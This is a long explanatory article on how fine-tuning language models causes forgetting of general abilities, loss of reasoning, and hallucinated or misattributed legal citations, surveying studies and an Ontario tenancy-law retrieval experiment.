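Tang and colleagues also used different kinds of tests from Joshi and colleagues. Almost all of the tests in Tang and colleagues' 33.2-point average require the model to write a response, often in a set format. Four of the nine categories in Joshi and colleagues' average only require it to choose among fixed answers, and scores in those categories change little. At the highest learning rate, they fell by 3 to 8 points, while scores on the tests that required writing fell by 20 to 49.

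Bar-exam training harmed the Qwen model in ways that a developer checking only MMLU would have missed. The model's MMLU score barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.6%, but its maths score fell from 72.3% to 52.9% and its instruction-following score from 73.3% to 50.4%. On average, scores fell by 16 points in the five written categories and by 2.4 points in the four fixed-answer ones.

An average can also hide losses, even at good settings. The chemistry model's general ability fell by 1.4 points on average, but its instruction following fell by nine points while its coding rose by nearly six.

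Fine-tuning sometimes lowers multiple-choice scores. The model trained on invented authors with ordinary SFT lost 19.6 points on MMLU. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), a paper on predicting such changes, tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on a small set of maths problems and tested it on a harder version of MMLU. Scores fell in every subject, from 0.1% in business to 12% in engineering, with a 3.7% drop in law.

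Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured forgetting on individual questions instead of averages. They counted the questions a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. For example, if accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, about 2% of all the questions should flip from right to wrong by luck alone. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training method in common use, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research had led them to expect. The tests were multiple-choice, so they may have missed some of the damage that shows up when a model writes text.

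The two papers from 2026 conflict less than they seem to from their headline numbers. Tang and colleagues measured what popular tuned models had lost, using tests sensitive to that loss. They did not retrain the 16 public models, so their results don't show how much a lower learning rate would have saved. Joshi and colleagues showed that a developer can avoid most of the loss on some tasks. This requires testing general ability while choosing the settings, and for the bar exam even that was not enough.

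Joshi and colleagues also checked whether severe forgetting could be detected without testing general ability. They tracked the loss on the new task during training and several measures of how far the weights had moved. Neither the loss nor these measures differed noticeably between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it. This is the most direct evidence that the housing-law developer could not have found the problem in the training logs.

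### Models that stop reasoning before they answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning in a separate field before they answer. Most fine-tuning data has no such field, because it contains only finished answers, such as a lawyer's reply to a tenant. Whether the developer omits the field from the training examples or includes it empty, SFT trains the model to answer without reasoning. If the field is empty, its closing marker always comes immediately after its opening marker. The model can learn this pattern very easily, and learning it lowers the loss.

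In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tried both formats on four models of seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each with LoRA on chemistry answers that included explanations but no reasoning field. Every 100 updates, they tested the models on chemistry, school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and code. They counted reasoning as valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer, whether or not it was correct.

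On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid reasoning in both formats. Their accuracy still rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer watching only the chemistry score would have seen steady improvement. Llama-R1-8B also produced no valid reasoning when the field was missing, but it did in 71% of its answers when the field was present and empty. Olmo-3-7B ended with valid reasoning in about 60% of its answers in both formats. In most of the rest, it started to reason and broke off.

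The habit spread to maths, which the training data didn't cover. After training with empty fields, Qwen3-8B gave valid reasoning on 60% of the school maths problems, and its overall accuracy was 80%. When it reasoned, it was right 98% of the time, which implies that it got about half of the remaining problems right. The lack of reasoning may not explain the whole gap, since the model could have skipped reasoning more often on hard problems. Olmo-3-7B's rate of valid reasoning in maths fell to 45% with no field and 80% with an empty one, while Llama-R1-8B's rates were 58% and 100%. Nemotron-7B kept reasoning on nearly every maths problem in both formats. Code was the least affected, although Llama-R1-8B's rate of valid reasoning there fell to 69% with no field, compared with 93% with an empty one.

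No format worked well for every model. Qwen3-8B did better without the field, while Olmo-3-7B and Llama-R1-8B did better with an empty one. A model's default format was often the worse choice.

The remedy that took the least work was to leave the empty field in the training examples but exclude it from the loss, so that training no longer rewarded the model for skipping its reasoning. With this change, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept high rates of valid reasoning on maths and code, and kept much more of their valid reasoning on chemistry than they did without it. But Qwen3-8B's best chemistry accuracy was 44% to 47% with exclusions of this kind, compared with 55% when the researchers filled the empty fields with reasoning written by another model, GPT-5-mini. For Llama-R1-8B, GPT-5-mini's reasoning restored valid reasoning to nearly 100% on all three tests. It was the worst option for Olmo-3-7B,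 which ended with valid reasoning on only 22% of the maths problems, against 69% with the empty field excluded from the loss. Developers therefore need to test a remedy on the model they are fine-tuning.

### Erased or unused abilities

When Qwen3-8B gets a sum wrong because it skipped its reasoning, it may still be able to do the sum. Researchers disagree about how much forgetting leaves the ability intact in this way. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, Kotha and colleagues argue in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs via Implicit Inference* (2024) that a model first infers what kind of task a prompt sets and then carries it out. On this view, fine-tuning distorts the inference but leaves the underlying abilities in place.

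Tang and colleagues use a formula that expresses the same idea. If $k$ stands for the kind of task, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, k)$$

Suppose that the base model tries to add up a tenant's list of missed payments 95% of the time, and gets the total right in 90% of those attempts. It then gives the right total in about 86% of cases. After legal tuning, it tries to add up the list only 40% of the time and otherwise writes general advice about arrears. The tenant now gets the right total in 36% of cases, although the model's arithmetic, $p(y \mid x, k)$, has not changed.

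Some of the evidence fits this account well. Qwen3-8B's 98% accuracy when it reasoned makes a loss of mathematical skill seem unlikely, and a nutrition model that reports carbohydrates in a greeting has clearly misjudged the task. Joshi and colleagues' bar-exam model could still choose the right answers to general-knowledge questions but had become worse at writing responses. Harmon and colleagues describe a model specialised for code that, when asked who the American president was, might answer and then continue by writing code. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

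Training data can also teach a model to bypass an ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes how a model may exploit a superficial feature that predicts the right answer in the fine-tuning data but not elsewhere. If most training answers about arrears involved two months' rent, the model could learn to double the monthly rent instead of adding up the missed payments. It would do well on validation questions from the same source but give the wrong total for a tenant who owed three months' rent.

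Other results are harder to explain by the model misjudging the task. One is the 19.6-point drop on MMLU, where the model only has to pick an answer. Rofin and colleagues found that runs with more forgetting had also moved further from the base model's internal representations, and they take this to mean that fine-tuning overwrites some of what the model originally learned. But a change in representations doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, and even a multiple-choice score can fall because the model no longer uses knowledge it still has. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish lost knowledge from unused knowledge.

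Both kinds of forgetting probably occur, but nobody has measured their proportions well. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in written and multiple-choice form. If the model can still pick the right answer but not produce it, some of the knowledge is still there. A developer can also add worked examples to the prompt or ask for the calculation by itself. If either works, the ability survived, but failure doesn't prove that it is gone, because another prompt might work. A new prompt or training format may be enough to restore an unused ability, while an erased one needs further training or a return to the base model.

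### Lost arithmetic in legal answers

Many legal questions include a calculation, so a model meant only for law still needs arithmetic. Suppose an act caps a deposit at five weeks' rent, and a tenant who pays £1,040 a month asks whether a deposit of £1,300 is lawful. The model has to know the rule and work out that the yearly rent is £12,480, the weekly rent £240 and the cap £1,200. If it knows the rule but gets the weekly rent wrong, it may cite the act correctly and still tell the tenant that an unlawful deposit is lawful.

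*More Than Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning for specialised fields, uses legal calculation as its example of this problem. It describes tasks that meet three conditions:

- The training data and the test draw on the same specialist knowledge.
- The test also depends on a general ability that the model already had.
- That ability gives the model no significant advantage in learning the specialist knowledge from the training data.

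The deposit question meets the third condition because a model can learn that the cap is five weeks' rent without multiplying anything. The paper argues that these tasks are harder than the usual tests of forgetting because the model has to combine a general ability with its new knowledge, while the usual tests check general abilities separately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that on legal questions requiring a calculation, the base model gets the relevant rule right 80% of the time and the arithmetic right 95% of the time. If the two are independent, it answers 76% of these questions correctly. Fine-tuning raises its accuracy on the rules to 95% but lowers its accuracy on the arithmetic to 70%, so it now answers only 66.5% correctly. If only one validation question in 50 involves a calculation, the average validation score will still go up.

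Tang and colleagues measured a comparable split in maths models rather than legal ones. They gave the models problems with instructions about presentation, such as writing only in lower case. Tuning raised the share of correct solutions from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the score for following the instructions fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. A user who needed both would often have been worse off with the tuned model. In one case the model solved the problem but broke the lower-case rule with a capital R.

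### Replaying general data

The simplest way to bring general ability into the training objective is replay, in which the developer mixes general examples with the legal ones. This raises $\lambda$, the weight on $L_{\text{general}}$, above zero. If one example in ten is general and each example counts equally, $\lambda$ is about 0.11. To a first approximation, one update now changes the general loss by

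$$\Delta L_{\text{general}} \approx -\eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{general}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{domain}} + \lambda \lVert \nabla L_{\text{general}} \rVert^2\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of the legal examples, which can raise the general loss. The second is the effect of the general examples, which can only lower it because the term is a square. Replay prevents forgetting when the second term is large enough to cancel any increase from the first. Unlike a lower learning rate, replay doesn't require smaller steps on legal material, although a large share of general examples leaves room for fewer legal examples in each batch.

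The best material for replay would be the base model's original training text, but *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* points out that most developers can't get it, because model makers keep some or all of it private. A developer can use public text instead, or have the base model write practice examples before tuning starts. According to Harmon and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues found that synthetic examples of this kind reduce forgetting.

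Some alternatives need no general data. One is to average the tuned model's weights with the base model's, but Harmon and colleagues found that merging models did not reliably help. In the experiment on invented authors, one averaging method lost 15.7 points of general ability, compared with 9.6 for ordinary SFT. Penalizing movement of the weights away from their original values cut the loss to 5.4 points without reducing accuracy on the new facts.

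Tang and colleagues leave the tuned model unchanged and add a second stage. The tuned model drafts an answer, and the original model takes the question and the draft and writes the final reply. This kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and brought general abilities to within 2.2 points of the original model's on average, but it requires running two models for every question. It may also do little about invented citations. The original model is instructed to treat the draft as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and if it has no information about the act, it can't detect that the act has no section 214.

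Replay directly protects only the abilities that its examples use. If the examples are all encyclopedia articles and polite conversation, the model may keep getting the tenant's arrears wrong.

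## Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

A legal training set can contain many section numbers that the base model never learned. The model learns such facts slowly during fine-tuning, and as it does, it starts to make mistakes on other facts it used to get right. It also learns to give a specific answer whether or not it knows the correct one. The evidence comes mostly from short questions about people and places, so applying it to statutes is partly an inference.

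### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Later studies build on the experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, and questions such as "Where was this person born?" and "What is the capital of this district?"

To find out which answers the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question 170 times before any fine-tuning. They used ten prompts, each with four worked examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then used these answers to sort the questions into four groups.

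| Group | What the base model did | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer was right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer was right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer was never right, but some random samples were | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers was right | 36% |

One question sorted as unknown asked where Benedict is. The model gave Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas as answers, but never the correct one, Hubbard County. The sorting seems to have identified questions the model could not answer, because no tuned model later got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

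Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each. They kept the mix of question types fixed and varied only the share of unknown facts, from none to all. Each model trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), long enough to reproduce every training answer. The test questions were about people and places that did not appear in training, so the new facts couldn't help answer them. A tuned model that scored lower than another had lost, or stopped using, more of the facts the base model knew. The researchers call both outcomes hallucination.

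### What happened as the model learned the unknown facts

The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Its accuracy on validation questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it could answer most of the known training questions but few of the unknown ones. Then it began to fit the unknown facts, and its accuracy on other questions fell. When half the training examples were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

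To test whether long training, rather than the unknown facts, caused this fall, the researchers removed those facts and retrained on the rest. At the early peak, models trained with and without the unknown facts did about equally well. After 50 epochs, those trained with the unknown facts were clearly worse, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Long training on known facts alone did very little harm.

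A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples the model had fitted, each as a fraction of the training set. Fitting unknown examples that made up a tenth of the training set therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. The same amount lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points on types of question absent from training, such as who founded a company.

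The model trained only on unknown facts lost the most accuracy. At its early peak, it still answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly, but after 50 epochs it answered only 55.8%. Training only on highly known facts kept the figure at 98.4%. The best overall score came from training on the "maybe known" group, which suggests that fine-tuning is most useful for making uncertain knowledge reliable.

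Early stopping prevented most of the damage in this experiment, but it may not for the housing-law model. Gekhman and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy on facts outside the training set, and each answer was only a few words long. The housing-law developer chooses it by average loss, which mostly reflects prose and, with a random split, also falls as the model memorises new section numbers. A developer who wants the model to learn those numbers also can't stop at the early peak in accuracy, because the model has learned few of them by then.

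### Citations as learned guesses

When a tuned model doesn't know an answer, it tends to imitate the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this by what lowers the loss. The base model has no useful link between an unfamiliar question and its answer, but it can still learn what such answers usually look like. The best guess that ignores the question is

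$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In SFT, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is simply how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. One training set spread the answers to unfamiliar questions evenly over A, B, C and D, while the other split them evenly between B and C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, each model's answers moved towards the mix of letters it had been trained on for unfamiliar questions.

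Every answer in the housing-law data ends in a citation, so the model should learn to produce a well-formed citation when it doesn't know the answer. This follows directly from Kang and colleagues' account, although they didn't test legal citations.

It also shows how the loss on a section number can fall without the model learning any law. Suppose, as a constructed case, that the answers could cite 300 sections. Half of the unfamiliar training answers cite the same ten sections, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 290. A model that treats all 300 as equally likely has a loss of $\ln 300$, or 5.7 nats, on the section number. If it learns only how often each section appears, the loss becomes

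$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 20 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 580 \approx 4.7$$

The loss would fall by the same amount on validation answers with the same mix of sections. Even a developer who measured the loss on citations separately would see it fall, although the model still couldn't tell which section answers which question. The model would often give a tenant with an unfamiliar problem one of the ten popular sections, which exists but doesn't apply.

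The model could also invent sections if it learned act names and section numbers separately. Suppose half of the training answers cite an act with 100 sections and half cite one with 300, and each act's sections are cited equally often. A third of all the cited section numbers are then above 100. If the model paired names and numbers at random, a third of its citations to the shorter act would be to sections that do not exist.

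### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

If the model's guesses imitate the training answers to unfamiliar questions, changing those answers should change the guesses. Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar examples in a trivia dataset with "I don't know". The tuned model then abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. In a comparison run, they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to examples chosen at random. The model tuned on this data also abstained, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. A legal developer therefore has to find out which provisions the base model knows before deciding where to add disclaimers in the training data.

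Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their half-unknown training set. At the early peak, the relabelled model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, the results were:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 430 | 570 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 363 | 224 | 413 |

Relabelling removed 346 wrong answers but also 67 right ones. It also made long training safer, since accuracy on the questions the model did answer was still 61.8% after 50 epochs.

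Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary tests discourage this behaviour. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing can never lower the expected score. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when

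$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kang and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning support the point about incentives. Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its answers instead of on example answers. In these experiments, a right answer scored +2 and a wrong one scored −3. In one version, abstaining also scored −3. A blind guess among four options averages −1.75, which is better than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. In the other version, abstaining scored 0, and the model learned to abstain instead.

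SFT doesn't score answers this way, so the argument applies less directly to the housing-law model. But a developer who picks the version with the most exact citation matches uses the kind of test that Kalai and colleagues criticise, since an invented section and an "I don't know" both score zero.

One objection to their proposal is that a model that abstains also withholds some right answers. Gekhman and colleagues' relabelled model gave up about one in six of them, and a user who wanted those answers may prefer a tool that guesses. A penalty also works only if the model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The case for abstaining is still strong for statutes, because a tenant may rely on a false citation but knows to keep looking if the model gives none.

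### Interference between similar facts

Imitating unfamiliar training answers explains what a model does when it doesn't know something, but not why it loses facts it did know. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of this loss. The researchers first repeated the earlier experiment on open models, using equal numbers of highly known and unknown facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 93% accuracy on known facts outside the training set within two epochs, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. A model trained without unknown facts finished at 95.8%.

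The researchers considered three explanations. Training might teach the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, new facts might use up limited storage, or new facts might disturb old ones that the network represents in a similar way. To tell these explanations apart, they taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

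The model completely learned both the facts about realistic names and those about random identifiers. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but by only about four with a million random identifiers. If the cause were a general habit of answering or a shortage of storage, the drops should have been similar. The researchers also tested partly realistic names. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points with purely random identifiers, and by 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more realistic.

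They account for this by treating the model's factual memory as a matrix that links a vector for each subject, $k$, to a vector for its answer, $u$. One training step on a new fact $j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a_j$ is the new answer and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. If "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar vectors, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score for Greece when someone asks about Milan. Milan's country is lost once Greece overtakes Italy.

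On this account, a model should forget a fact more easily if it only slightly favored the correct answer over the alternatives. That fits the results for "maybe known" facts, where accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. The theory predicts which facts are at greater risk, but not how far accuracy will fall.

In a legal question, the subject is the tenant's problem and the answer is the section number. When the researchers replaced the country names with random labels, realistic place names still caused about 40 points of forgetting, so section numbers probably don't prevent forgetting just because they look arbitrary. Similarity between questions is more likely to cause it. If a developer trains a model on the notice rules in a new tenancy act, the model may be most likely to forget the notice rules in other tenancy acts, which it used to cite correctly.

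### How shared wording spreads the errors

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that both the wording of the questions and the names in them matter. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them before fine-tuning, so they knew which facts were new to it.

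When all the fine-tuning examples of one type, such as universities, were about unknown people, the model's accuracy on the universities of known people fell by more than half. Accuracy on other types also fell, but much less. Even a few unknown facts did serious harm if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. Including some known facts of that type made the decline much more gradual. Similarly, a batch of questions about an entirely new statute could do more damage than the same number of questions about new provisions mixed with questions about familiar ones.

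The researchers traced the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it predicts the next one. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. In a tenancy question, the model would give less weight to the detail that decides which section applies and more to phrasing found in hundreds of other questions.

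They then rewrote reasoning tasks in four ways to test how the errors spread. Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy on the original task by 25.6 points.

| Test task compared with the training task | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9 |

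Errors spread far more through similar wording than through similar meaning. Legal training sets often repeat a few templates, especially when another model wrote the questions, so errors could easily spread from one area of law to another.

### Freezing weights, self-distillation and a final round of known facts

If a developer only wants to change a model's style or format, the simplest protection is to stop the model from learning new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this by training only the attention weights and freezing the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The model learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on known facts outside the training set. Training only the feed-forward layers gave almost the same result as ordinary SFT. According to one appendix, training all the attention weights was not enough to prevent forgetting, but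 it was enough in the paper's own results for the small Qwen model.

Freezing doesn't help a developer who needs the model to learn section numbers. For that case, the researchers used self-distillation, which adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}\left(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The copy was made after one epoch of training on known facts, so it had learned the question format but no new facts. Using the untouched base model instead gave worse results.

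| Method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Penalty on moving the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only LoRA's small matrices was enough to learn the new facts, but it still caused most of the forgetting. Self-distillation worked much better because it directly constrains the competing answers, whereas a penalty on the weights discourages all changes equally, including those that would not damage any stored fact.

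Dang and colleagues found a remedy that needs no change to the loss function, which is to train on unknown facts first and finish with known ones. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even 5% at the end worked much better than mixing the same examples in at random. Accuracy also improved on types of fact that the final examples didn't cover, so the benefit didn't come only from repeating particular answers. The model also went back to giving more weight to the names.

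### A preference score that hid the loss of facts

Ordinary training data mixes facts with advice, stories and instructions. To see whether the same problem arises with such data, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. After each epoch, they measured factual accuracy and a preference score. The accuracy test used 229 questions that the base model had answered reliably when they sorted the facts. The preference score was the share of 200 responses that a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, preferred to reference answers, with ties counting as half.

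| Method | Base | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Preference at epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.803 | 0.795 | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 0.821 | 0.817 | 0.834 | 0.847 | 0.843 | 0.852 | 52.3% |
| Attention weights only | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.847 | 0.860 | 47.2% |

The columns from the base model to epoch 5 show factual accuracy. Under ordinary SFT, accuracy rose for three epochs, probably because the model was learning to answer in the expected form, then fell by 6.6 points in the fourth. The model answered 188 questions correctly before tuning, 199 after epoch 3, and 184 after epoch 4.

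The preference score rose from about 39% for the base model to a peak of 50.5% at epoch 4. A developer who looked only at that score would have released the epoch 4 version, even though it had lost a net 15 facts since epoch 3 and was slightly less accurate than the base model.

The paper reports ordinary SFT's preference scores only for the base model and epoch 4, so we don't know how much lower the score would have been at epoch 3. The difference could have been very small, since the base model's own score varied between 37.8% and 39.8% across three runs. The factual result is also uncertain because it comes from one training run, and comparing later epochs with the highest score tends to exaggerate a decline. The four-question difference from the base model could easily be due to chance.

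The developer uses the preference score for the same purpose as a validation loss, to choose which version to keep. Here it favoured a version with better responses but fewer correct facts. A short factual quiz after each epoch would have shown that this version got fewer facts right.

### How far the damage reaches

The harm from unknown facts seems to fade on tasks that look very different from the training data. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, tuned one copy of each model on known facts and another on unknown facts, then measured the gap between them. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after full training:

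| Test | Tuned on known facts | Tuned on unknown facts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of question | 38.5% | 24.8% | 13.7 |
| Other questions from the same collection | 36.6% | 28.9% | 7.7 |
| Questions from a similar collection | 32.1% | 23.8% | 8.3 |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 66.7% | 0.4 |

The gap nearly disappeared on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. This suggests that unknown facts are not the main reason a tuned model gets worse at unrelated tasks such as adding up rent arrears. A high learning rate or a narrow answer format could cause that decline even if the training set contained no unknown facts.

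However, the comparison is between two tuned models, so it would also show no gap if both had lost the same amount of general ability. And Gong and colleagues' distant test was multiple-choice, a format that often misses such losses.

They also found that changing the prompt removed much of the gap. With techniques such as worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, the Llama model tuned on unknown facts rose from 24.8% to 39.0% on the original kind of question, while the model tuned on known facts rose only from 38.5% to 42.2%. Many of the facts that seemed lost were therefore still in the weights, so such a prompt might recover provisions that the base model cited correctly. It can't help with a provision that the model never learned, unless the prompt includes the section number.

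## Citing Ontario tenancy law with and without retrieval

Retrieval software looks up likely provisions and puts them, with their section numbers, in the prompt alongside the question. In June 2026, Asaria and colleagues tested whether a model can cite Ontario tenancy law with fine-tuning alone or needs retrieval. Fine-tuning alone cut fabricated citations from 81% to about 15%, but the model still usually cited the wrong provision. Retrieval eliminated fabricated citations and tripled the score, although about half the answers still missed the governing provision.

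### Four versions of one model

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and 358 provisions from Ontario's tenancy act and its main regulation. The base model and a version with SFT answered without retrieval. Two more versions, one untuned and one with SFT, chose from retrieved provisions. The tuned versions used LoRA and the 1,473 synthetic question-and-citation pairs described earlier. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (Yasuno, 2026) had already studied fine-tuning and retrieval separately on Japanese river engineering standards, and Asaria and colleagues also tested them together.

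All four versions answered the same 27 real questions. Nobody had yet verified the reference citations by hand.

| Version | Score | Fabricated citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.00 | 81% |
| SFT alone | 0.148 | 14.8% |
| Retrieval alone | 0.44 | 0% |
| SFT and retrieval | 0.481 | 0% |

A citation is a full match if both the section and subsection are right. It gets half credit if the section is right but the subsection is wrong, which can be generous. Section 26(3) of Ontario's *Residential Tenancies Act, 2006* lets a landlord show a home to prospective tenants without written notice once the tenancy is due to end. Section 26(1) covers emergencies and entry with the tenant's consent. A model that cited 26(1) for a viewing would earn half a point for sending the tenant to a rule that doesn't cover viewings.

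With SFT alone, the model's score and fabrication rate are both 0.148 by coincidence. It earned four of the 27 available points, and about 15% of its citations referred to provisions that don't exist.

### From fabricated to misattributed citations

If each answer contained one citation, the base model gave 22 fabricated citations and five real but wrong ones. After SFT, the model gave four fabricated citations and 23 real ones. It earned only four points in total, so at least 19 of the 23 were not the exact provision needed, though some may have had the right section and the wrong subsection. SFT mostly replaced fabricated citations with misattributed ones.

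This act's sections run from 1 to 246 without a gap, and later amendments have inserted others, such as 47.1. A model that had learned only to write "section" and a whole number from 1 to 246 would never name a nonexistent section, although it could still invent a subsection. Much of the fall in fabrication could come from the model learning simple patterns like this one.

A likely explanation is that the model learned the form of a citation without reliably learning which provision went with which problem. Kang and colleagues' account of unfamiliar questions predicts the same result. Long passages of prose probably didn't weaken the training signal from the section numbers, because the training pairs consisted of questions and citations.

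The experiment may understate what SFT could do, because about 15% of the synthetic pairs covered sections held out of training. If the real questions were spread over the act in the same way, about four of the 27 concerned a section the tuned model had never trained on. A developer building a tool for this one act would train on all of it. But even if the tuned model got full marks on those four questions, its score would rise only to about 0.30, well below the score for retrieval alone.

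### Why an existence check is not enough

A developer who checked only whether each cited provision exists would pass 85% of the SFT model's citations, although at most 15% were full matches. The check would correctly show a large improvement over the base model, but it would be a poor measure of whether a tenant could rely on the answer.

The gap can be even wider for more capable models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 current models closed-book on Colombian law. Of the 5,140 citations they checked, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real but wrong provision, and 1.6% pointed to one that doesn't exist. An existence check would therefore pass 98.4% of the citations, even though almost half of those are wrong.

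Changing only the prompt can also reduce fabrication. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested how well 21 models recall legal cases, and found that instructions to admit uncertainty reduced some of the confident fabrication but did not make the citations more accurate.

Misattributed citations may be harder for a tenant to notice than invented ones. A tenant who looks up a section that doesn't exist finds nothing and has reason to distrust the answer. But if a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give before entering and the model cites section 26(1), the tenant finds a genuine provision about entry and may conclude that the landlord needs no notice at all. The usual requirement of 24 hours' written notice is in section 27(1). A citation to a nearby section can still help, because a reader who opens the act at section 26 will see section 27 directly below it.

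*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, separates three kinds of citation failure: the source does not exist, the report misrepresents its content, or the source does not apply to the point it is cited for. Checking whether the source exists detects only the first kind.

Language models are uneven at detecting the other two. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models claims about recent New York decisions and asked whether each decision supported the claim. The strongest models reached 97% accuracy, but models were worse at noticing missing support than direct contradiction. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), leading models accepted 40% to 63% of citations to authorities that discussed the right topic but made a different point. Citing section 26(1) to answer a question about notice is this kind of error, so an automated reviewer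 might well miss it.

### How retrieval removes fabrication

Retrieval starts with an embedding model, which turns each provision into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Asaria and colleagues used a small one, bge-small. The system converts the tenant's question in the same way, finds the provisions whose lists are closest to the question's, and puts them in the prompt. The language model then cites one of them.

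Every provision on that list comes from the 358 in the collection, so any provision the model cites from it exists. Asaria and colleagues say this brings fabrication to zero "by construction". A program that picked a provision from the list at random would also have a fabrication rate of zero. The guarantee holds only if the citation comes from the list, because a model given the right provisions can still write a different number.

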